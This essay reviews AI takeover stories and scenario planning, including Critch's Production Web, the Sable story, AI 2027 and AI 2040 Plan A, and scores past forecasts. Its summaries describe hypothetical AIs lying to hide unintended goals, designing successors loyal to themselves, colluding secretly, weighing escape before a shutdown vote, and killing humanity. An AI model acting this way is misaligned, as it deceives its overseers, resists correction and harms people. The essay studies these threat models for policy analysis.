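In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano told an audience a takeover story and said that some risk would remain even if he cut almost everything in the talk, because each factor only made the situation a bit worse. If so, multiplying the factors' probabilities together would understate the risk. But the story can't show how much risk would remain.

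### Critch's story with the roles changed

Many takeover stories have one AI to blame. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote several that don't in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), including three versions of "The Production Web".

In the first version, companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. People eventually realize that the companies' objectives are a threat, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

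In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end in extinction.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off rejoins the others. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

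Critch tested which details the ending depends on by swapping the roles. It doesn't depend on the order of automation or on the banks' failure to adapt. But in all three versions, the companies' software pursues objectives that nobody chose, left over from training it to be productive, so he didn't test whether the ending depends on that. One critic asked why a company whose AI did serve its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Critch could answer that factory owners have often polluted the air they breathe themselves, because each gains more from production than they lose from their own share of the smoke. A fourth version, in which every AI serves its owners faithfully, would have tested whether competition alone leads to the same ending.

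### Sable and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to a catastrophe caused by a single AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the second part, "One Extinction Scenario," begins when a company named Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable. Sable later wipes out humanity with an engineered cancer.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes to the story in the group's 40-minute video about the book. The video simplifies or drops several plot points, including two that the takeover story doesn't seem to need: the separate waves of the pandemic and a large set of math problems that Galvanic gives Sable.

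They also made Sable reason in words, like existing AI systems. In the book, it reasons in strings of numbers, which the leading models didn't do at the time, though AI in Context thought they plausibly could within a few years. This change matters more because developers who can read an AI's reasoning have another chance to notice a plan. The writer then has to explain why the plan doesn't appear in the reasoning or why nobody acts on it.

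Reviewers accepted that the book was urgent and easier to read than its authors' earlier work, but several rejected its way of arguing. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the technology, complained that the book offers vague theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. Mechanize is right that Sable's victory isn't evidence that a real AI would win. But a story can still be useful for showing which premises need evidence, as long as the authors then provide it.

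Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing, but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. She was writing about the whole book, but if her complaint also applies to the Sable story, it is more serious than Mechanize's, because the best reason to include such a story is to make the premises clear.

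### How five authors made *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They published it on April 3, 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, once according to the website and many times according to the preface to the printable version.

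About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, along with comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on technical work. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercise as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The game starts in April 2027, after an American company has automated coding and China has stolen the AI, because this was the last point in the scenario that its authors felt was anything like a robust prediction. In most games somebody builds superintelligence, though it doesn't always follow human intentions. Every game includes cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war. The later part of *AI 2027* is therefore one of many courses its authors had considered.

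The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. China, which has less computing power, steals one of the company's models in early 2027. By September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It has goals that its developers didn't intend, and it lies about research that could expose those goals. Researchers become suspicious and write a memo, which someone leaks to the press. A committee of company leaders and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project only two months behind.

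In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of people's. Agent-5 wins the government's trust with excellent advice and uses the rivalry with China to get military power and robot factories. The American and Chinese AI systems then secretly cooperate, and both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030. AI 2027 puts the last real chance for people to keep control much earlier, in December 2027.

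In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, brings in outside researchers and catches the copies contradicting each other. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. The president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals. The company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee and makes a deal with China's misaligned AI. Humanity survives, but a small group holds enormous power, which it happens to use mostly well.

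AI 2027 bases its race ending on what seemed most plausible to its writers. Its slowdown ending instead describes what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. That is closer to writing backward from a chosen outcome, which Kokotajlo had criticized. AI 2027 says the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. The close votes that lead to the two endings aren't evidence that the endings are about equally likely.

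### Why the scenario is set in 2027

In November 2025, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. An invented forecast shows how this can happen:

| Year AGI arrives | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 48% |

Here 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median is 2029 and AGI has a 75% chance of arriving after 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

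### A future without accidents

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives Max Harms's own views rather than the institute's. Harms praised the AI 2027 scenario and called its race ending the only realistic path, saying the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". His main criticism was that the course of events is "unrealistically smooth". Choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, in which plans leave no room for trouble. In reality, wars, scandals and new laws will interrupt events, and he thinks they can slow AI down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up.

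Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight steps lead to a takeover and that each has a 75% chance of taking 3 months and a 25% chance of taking 9 months, independently of the others. A story without delays takes 24 months and has a probability of:

0.75⁸ ≈ 10%

A story in which only the third step is late has a probability of about 3%, so the smooth story is more likely than any other single story. But the average time is 36 months, and the smooth story has a 90% chance of being too fast.

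The scenario's month-by-month dates made its pace easy to criticize, but a critic who checks one step at a time could miss this fault. In the example, 3 months is the best guess for every step, so nobody could single out one as wrong. Harms himself wrote "Full agreement" about two of the early periods. He saw the problem by looking outside the story, at how large projects usually go.

### Defenses that stay the same

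In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection. In the scenario, the leading AI gains vast powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though the scenario's own list of technologies includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second strongest can install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. These defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that was already powerful might not attack if there was a high chance the attack would partly fail.

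The detail clearly helped here. Buterin couldn't have made this objection to the bare claim that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because that claim doesn't list any technologies to compare it with.

His objection holds only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run the defenses, the AI can't disable all the defenses by hacking, and people still want to defend themselves. In the race ending, governments trust Consensus-1, and the Chinese AI that might have helped people has already sided against them. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people would have a strong AI on their side, and would see any need for it, than about biology.

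Timing also limits the objection. People lose control at the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack, so defenses that arrive in 2029 may be too late to prevent the takeover even if they prevent the extinction. Harms doubted that an AI in that position would need a biological weapon at all. The claim that people lose control doesn't depend on the weapon, though the claim that everyone dies suddenly does.

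If Buterin is right, letting one company or country get far ahead is dangerous even when its intentions are good, because nobody else could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He still favored slowing the development of superintelligence, but also wanted defensive technology to spread widely.

### Rivals and escape plans

In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. Harms thought the leading companies were much closer together, partly because researchers change jobs and talk at parties. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* also asks why one company's dominance should last. A commenter replied that OpenBrain is the name for whichever company leads, but this doesn't address how large the lead would be.

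The AI Futures Project later dropped this assumption. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind. The project gives the state of the industry in early 2026 as its reason. The original lead was specific enough to compare with the leads of real companies, and the project changed it when it no longer fit.

Harms found another problem by comparing the two endings. AI 2027 judges that the risk of discovery outweighs the benefit to Agent-4 of escaping from its datacenter, though it allows that this may be wrong. Harms answered that Agent-4 does have a reason to escape, because OpenBrain shuts it down in the slowdown ending. An AI that could foresee such a close vote would presumably prepare for losing it.

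### What detail can hide

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* also objects to how quickly the White House acts in the story, noticing a problem, setting up a committee and getting a vote within about a month. Critics can find such faults easily because the story states its events and dates, but omitted events are harder to notice. Harms listed several possible shocks, including a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. A single story can't cover every combination of such shocks, and Harms encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the tabletop games ended.

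The two endings can also make the scenario seem to cover more possibilities than it does. They share everything before October 2027, including the rapid automation of AI research, and both lead to superintelligence. Neither depicts slow progress, although Harms thought everyone involved gave at least a 5% chance that AI wouldn't transform the world within twenty years.

Revision can hide weaknesses too. Suppose a critic asks why the government doesn't step in, and the author adds that officials are busy with a crisis abroad. The story now also depends on that crisis. An author who answers fifty objections this way will have a very convincing story that depends on fifty extra conditions, so Marcus's objection about improbable plots will apply more strongly.

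Authors can limit the damage by saying which events they doubt. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. In that case there would be no memo to leak, and probably no vote on whether to slow down.

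## Scenarios written to test policies

Planners have used scenarios to prepare for the future since the 1950s. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organization RAND, described ways a nuclear war might begin and continue, so that officials would think through events they preferred not to imagine. Pierre Wack later brought the method to the oil company Shell, where he gave managers several futures to prepare for without telling them which one to expect.

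In 1972 Wack's team also wrote out the future that most managers expected, steady growth with cheap oil. That future required three "miracles": companies had to find huge new oil fields, producing countries had to keep selling as much as customers wanted, and a supply with almost no spare capacity had to continue without interruption. The price of oil roughly quadrupled after the Arab embargo of October 1973.

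Shell's success made the method famous, but research gives it only modest support. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In an experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette (2023) reviewed earlier reviews and found little firm evidence on how well the different kinds of scenario planning work. Comparing companies doesn't settle whether the method works, since well-run companies may be more likely to plan.

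In Tetlock's exercises, scenarios made experts' forecasts worse. That is compatible with the other findings, because someone who has imagined more futures may be better prepared for surprises and still overestimate how likely each future is.

### Asking what happens next

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed testing a plan by trying to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Unlike scenario planning, which usually explores many futures, scenario scrutiny looks for the point where a single plan would fail.

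Some proposals fail as soon as someone tries to write a scenario about them, because they contain no specifics. Anyone writing a scenario about "democratic, multinational" development of AGI, for example, has to decide which countries get a vote and what happens when one of them is outvoted, and the proposer may discover that they had no answer.

Other proposals rest on a bad analogy between AGI and past automation. Past automation created new jobs, so governments might plan to retrain workers whom AGI replaces. In a scenario where AI does all office work, those workers move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to ask whether there are enough such jobs, and how long automated researchers would take to build robots that can do the manual ones.

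"Beat China to AGI" has a different fault, which is that it leaves out what the United States would do after winning. AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks, "Then what?" If China started its own crash program and was a year behind, the United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, negotiating or enjoying its economic growth.

Planners can also assume, without saying so, that somebody will act against their own interests. Someone proposing an international safety agreement may overlook that the signatory countries would otherwise be racing and will probably look for ways out.

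The last example concerns liability laws, which make developers pay for harm their AI causes. The test adds such a law to *AI 2027* at the point when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it hardly affects this decision. AI Futures Project accepts that a supporter of the law might instead be worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts could still enforce it. The test then at least shows that the two sides disagree about the danger rather than the law.

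### How a pause led back to verification

AI Futures Project found one of these faults in its own work. The team was writing a scenario with recommendations for the US government, and wanted the United States and China in the story to agree to pause before either built an AI better than any human programmer. They then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides were keeping it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash program to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

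A small example with invented numbers shows why checking matters. Each country values a pause by both at 3, racing in secret while the other pauses at 4, a race between the two at 1, and pausing while the other races at 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so the pause isn't an equilibrium. Now suppose inspectors detect a secret project with probability p, and the other country then starts racing too. If the other country is keeping the agreement, cheating is worth:

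4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is the better choice once p is above one third.

The finished scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, puts the deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so someone has to start the work by 2027 or 2028, possibly before any president has decided to seek a deal. The team says this discovery changed its policy priorities.

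A pause needs verification, which requires equipment that takes time to develop. This finding doesn't depend on the plot, and people might have reached it by making an ordinary project schedule. Nobody has tested whether people find more of these problems by writing a story than by making a schedule.

Verification doesn't guarantee that the deal will last, either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an obligation, but not why it should keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. In the example, if advances in AI raise the value of undetected cheating from 4 to 7, inspectors need to catch more than two thirds of secret projects instead of one third. The deal could therefore fail even though inspectors are as good as before.

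### What a pass is worth

The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but the lack of one is a reason to reject the bid. Likewise, the team treats being able to write a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, and failing to write one as a serious warning.

This is sensible because a determined author can write a story in which almost any policy works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors can write a plausible scenario for 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. If a reader initially thinks a plan has a 20% chance of being good, seeing a plausible scenario for it raises that to only 27%, while learning that the authors failed to write one lowers it to 6%.

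AI Futures Project suggests testing a policy meant to help only a little by adding it to a default scenario for the future. If the ending doesn't change, the group suggests looking for a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the story to reach it.

The team also admits that scenarios have drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. It also doesn't show which events the author is sure of, because saying that the government nationalizes AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward in a story. Readers may therefore argue over details that don't affect the conclusion. Footnotes and supplements can help, but they make the text even longer.

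Two of the drawbacks also affect the author. An author who has worked out most of a story may forget the parts they skipped and become overconfident in it. They may also fixate on one path and, because of the simulation heuristic, overestimate how likely it is. AI Futures Project's remedies are outside reviewers, several scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would work in many of them. Reviewers can find gaps, but reading the same story may lead them to overestimate its likelihood too.

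### When leaders ignore their incentives

A reader commenting on the proposal objected to the question about equilibrium, arguing that under President Trump, tariffs and export controls seemed to follow ego or whim more than the interests of the country or any large group. For example, an insult from China's leader on national television could change American policy enormously while leaving both countries' incentives basically the same.

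AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this. In a footnote, it allows that actors may fail to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but asks the author to state the reason. That works for a known weakness, such as two agencies that don't share information, but less well for impulsive decisions, because the author can't know which ones will happen.

The team's tabletop exercises don't solve this, because players follow the goals and incentives of their assigned roles. A planner could instead run the same game several times and make one leader act against their interests at a random point in each. This would expose deals that survive only if every leader stays calm.

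### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The largest application of scenario scrutiny so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors published on July 9, 2026. In the story, a deal delays AI companies from building superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than they otherwise would have.

Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Companies must publish their AI research, which lets dozens of others catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts and uses it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If the deal collapses, the data centers built under it are supposed to be destroyed, so that nobody gains by breaking it.

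The text also describes four rival plans. The United States could sabotage other countries' projects (Plan B), use its lead to slow down somewhat for safety (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D) or seek a complete halt (Plan S).

AI Futures Project says that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and what follows is a prediction. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. This lets the authors study the plan's effects, but not whether the American government would have an incentive to act this way.

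A reader of Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' launch post, *AI 2040* (2026), asked why the government in the story doesn't take over the AI companies, given that the public distrusts them and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Candidates competing to sound toughest would have a strong motive to promise a takeover, and the reader pointed to existing legal powers that might allow it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he has a related regret, which is that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first because it may be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. The authors had spent about a year on the project, so writers can miss a better order of events even after long scrutiny.

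Tom Davidson found a more technical problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal holds back AI software, but computing power keeps growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. He uses the authors' own estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would be faster by a factor of:

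5⁴ = 625

A process that would have taken a year would take about 14 hours. The factor of five is uncertain. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for the effect of a tenfold change, which puts the total speedup between 150 and about 4,100.

The plan to destroy the new data centers is meant to prevent this, but it has to work almost perfectly. Destroying 99% of the computing power in 2040 would still leave 100 times the 2030 amount, enough to make the explosion 25 times faster. Larsen suggests writing a version of the plan that limits computing power instead of software. This objection relies on growth figures that a one-page call for a slowdown wouldn't have contained.

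### The number of things that must go right

Many people who responded to Plan A thought it needed too much luck. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, collects their comments. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wrote that on first reading he felt too many unlikely things had to go right. He took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, but later thought the obvious explanation was that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants plans that can adapt more easily.

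thezvi replies that every detailed future includes unlikely events, and that a good plan to change the world has to bring some of them about. The reply is right about the plot, since nobody needs all its details to come true. It doesn't help with the conditions that the plan can't do without, such as China's consent. Several critics thought China would never accept a deal that kept it behind, and that the United States would never accept one that didn't.

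Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, argues that strong transparency and verification would do much of the good even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. If he is right, not every step in the story is necessary for the plan to work. In the story, companies resume development in January 2030, after they become confident that they can prevent the theft of AI models. Larsen says the plan doesn't depend on this date, because companies could stay paused for longer, but it matters somewhat that experts can eventually agree on whether such theft is possible.

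Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. These estimates imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

A low number like this would count heavily against a forecast, but a recommendation has to be compared with the alternatives. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% under Plan A, 45% under a milder plan and 50% with no plan (the last two figures are invented). Each percentage point that campaigners add to the chance of Plan A then lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points, while each point added to the chance of the milder plan lowers it by 0.05 points. Campaigners should prefer the milder plan only if their work would raise its chances more than seven times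 as much, which is possible if Plan A has almost no chance of being adopted.

The comparison depends on the 50%, which many critics reject. According to thezvi, the loudest objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the drawbacks of a slowdown. Vitalik Buterin wrote that he doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence will arrive by 2030. If he were confident of the first, he would side with the detractors, and if he were confident of the second, he would be closer to the authors. Nate Soares, by contrast, doubted that the plan would work as written, though he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He hoped that attempting it would persuade leaders to stop completely.

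Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found the scenario's economics weak and had doubts about everything based on it. But the recommendations mostly don't rely on the scenario's enormous economic growth, so weak economics gives little reason to doubt them. A deal to prevent an uncontrolled race, for example, could still make sense if the economy grew slowly. The growth matters more to the payments meant to support people who lose their jobs.

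Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, noted that readers of any text of this kind can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. The handover of power to AI in 2040, for instance, might be the authors' ideal or only the best outcome they thought they could get. A supplement separates the hopes from the predictions, but few people who hear about the plan will read the supplement.

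Larsen notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. This makes comparisons unfair to Plan A, because its faults are easier to see than those of a vaguer plan. But the extra detail isn't evidence that Plan A is better than a plan nobody has written out.

### Sets of shorter scenarios

Governments and institutes more often write several less detailed scenarios. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, draws on more than 70 experts and describes five futures. It scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five uncertainties.

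| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI "Wild West" | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Capability | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

GO-Science left new British policies out of the stories so that officials could add their own and see how they perform. For example, a law that regulates only the companies that create the most advanced models could work in the three scenarios where access is low, because a few companies control the technology. It would probably fail in the two where access is high, because anyone can modify a powerful model. GO-Science likewise concludes that rules may have to cover every developer and user when access is high.

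Global cooperation never scores above 3 in the table, so officials can't use the five scenarios to study a world in which countries work together closely. GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favorable, so that policymakers would have problems to solve. The scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how likely trouble is. Members of the public who discussed them found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, as one would expect from this selection.

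*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or many control it. In "Plateau", progress slows until a leading company makes one last huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, freely available models keep AI cheap and useful. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, people remove its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments. By comparing the two endings, a government can see that whether to allow such releases depends on how capable the next models are.

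CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can automate its own research. Treating each as yes or no gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. If that judgment is wrong, the team discarded plausible scenarios before testing any policy against them.

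The team also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought these less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. It assigned no probabilities to the scenarios it kept, so the number that end badly reflects the team's selection and can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

CFG's first draft assumed that the arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Outside experts who reviewed it suggested that the two countries might settle into a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings.

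Checking every combination of factors soon becomes impossible. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a study of European competition law that faced 486 combinations and mostly examined one factor at a time instead. Another study used expert forecasts to reduce more than 15 million combinations of 14 factors to four scenarios. But examining factors separately can mislead. For example, fast AI progress might be welcome if making AI safe is easy but disastrous if it is hard.

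### One deep scenario or several shallow ones

A single detailed scenario is better for finding steps planned in the wrong order. GO-Science recommends stronger international collaboration because, in all its scenarios, challenges were harder to manage without it. The advice may be good, but stated so briefly it is close to the empty appeals that testing policies against scenarios is meant to expose. A writer has to spell out the agreement to ask who would inspect the data centers, discover that the inspection equipment doesn't exist, and schedule its development two years earlier.

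Several short scenarios are better than one detailed scenario for finding out whether a plan depends on one kind of future. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives by 2040 unless governments go to extraordinary lengths to stop it. "AI Disappoints" and "Plateau" describe worlds in which it doesn't arrive by then. Under Plan A, governments in those worlds would inspect nearly every large data center and restrict research for years to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Adding detail to *AI 2040* would not have revealed this drawback, because the whole story assumes rapid progress.

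A planner could use the two methods in turn, first testing Plan A against the short scenarios and finding that its value depends heavily on how fast AI improves. That is a question for forecasters, and Convergence Analysis considers finding such questions one of the main uses of scenario planning. The planner could then write two detailed scenarios, one in which progress is fast and one in which it stalls in 2031, and use the second to work out when governments should notice the stall and begin lifting the restrictions.

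## How past fiction and scenarios compare with what happened

Planners who want to know how fast AI will improve can check how accurate earlier stories and scenarios were, but the examples people remember are a poor guide because they tend to be the ones that came true. In 1898 Morgan Robertson published a short novel about the *Titan*, a supposedly unsinkable liner that hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic and sinks with too few lifeboats. The *Titanic* sank in the same way fourteen years later. People still cite the novel as a prophecy without considering the many stories about ships that stayed afloat.

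Some invented numbers show how many such hits luck alone could produce. Suppose writers publish 10,000 stories about the future, each with ten specific claims, and each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true:

10,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 100

Someone could fill a book about visionary writers with a hundred correct predictions, even if none of those writers had any foresight. A fair test has to fix the list of predictions before anyone looks at the results, and count the misses too.

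### Scoring the science fiction writers

In 2022, Arb Research, a small research consultancy, checked how well Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of twentieth-century science fiction, had predicted the future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study because critics often dismissed long-range forecasts by saying that past ones had failed. Arb collected predictions from their nonfiction and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, about 44% of Asimov's predictions were correct, compared with 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's.

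Whether 44% is good depends on how hard the predictions were. It would be a very good score for predictions of unlikely inventions, but a poor one for predictions as easy as people still driving cars in ten years. Arb therefore also rated difficulty, but this is a matter of judgment, and it is harder to judge when the rater already knows what happened. In "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine", Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov and unimpressed by Heinlein.

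The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year in "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy". He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing people he remembered for their successes. Nearly all of them did badly, and he put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. Luu also thought Arb's grading was too generous. In his view, the people who predicted well knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the others mostly extended a favorite trend or expected one technology to solve everything.

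A forecaster's score can depend as much on who grades the predictions as on the predictions themselves. Kurzweil judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 to be correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half correct.

Neither Arb nor Luu scored the plots of novels. Asimov's 44% comes from predictions he meant to be accurate, so it gives little reason to trust "Runaround" as a forecast.

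### Kokotajlo's history of the years to 2026

Scenarios are easier to score than novels because the author means the events seriously and gives dates. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so he couldn't have adjusted it to fit the boom that followed. The table compares some of its main predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | What happened |
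|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero reached a high human level in late 2022 |
| Companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones | 2024 | Mostly right, though OpenAI released the larger GPT-4.5 in early 2025 |
| Developers use trial-and-error training to turn language models into agents | 2025 | Right, with the first major steps in 2024 |
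| AI assistants come into their own | 2026 | Right for programming, where they were earning billions of dollars by early 2026 |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide people into separate online worlds | By 2026 | AI propaganda exists but has had much less effect than this |

Introducing *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing the errors on chips, Diplomacy and propaganda. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but his account is broadly accurate. Kokotajlo's main errors about technology were in expecting developments too late. His clearest failure was in predicting how people would use the technology on each other.

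The record is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Kokotajlo's scenario became famous partly because it proved accurate, so a fair comparison would also score the other vignettes people wrote around the same time. It would also account for what well-informed people already expected in 2021. If most researchers who followed language models expected them to become larger, more popular and more like agents, Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing this down, but he showed less foresight than if he had been alone in expecting it.

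### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its predicted pace of progress with the actual pace. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the world takes ten, the actual pace is 60% of the predicted one. On February 12, 2026, they estimated that measured quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

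| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

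*AI 2027*'s prediction for the coding score was further off than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the prediction was made. *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13 points, and the score rose by 2.5. Respondents to a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite also guessed too high, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the real figure was 81%. But they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual combined revenue, so *AI 2027* seems to have predicted revenue better than they did.

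The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%. They were grading themselves, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that made them look worse.

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were also accurate. Computer-using assistants appeared mid-year and struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of these predictions were easy to get right. *AI 2027* says that the leading company has a written document describing how its models should behave, which Lifland and Kokotajlo admit was already true when they published.

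In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in August. They also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping them is defensible because old predictions are a poor guide to the current pace, but it removed one of their clearest misses, so part of the increase may come from the change in what they measured.

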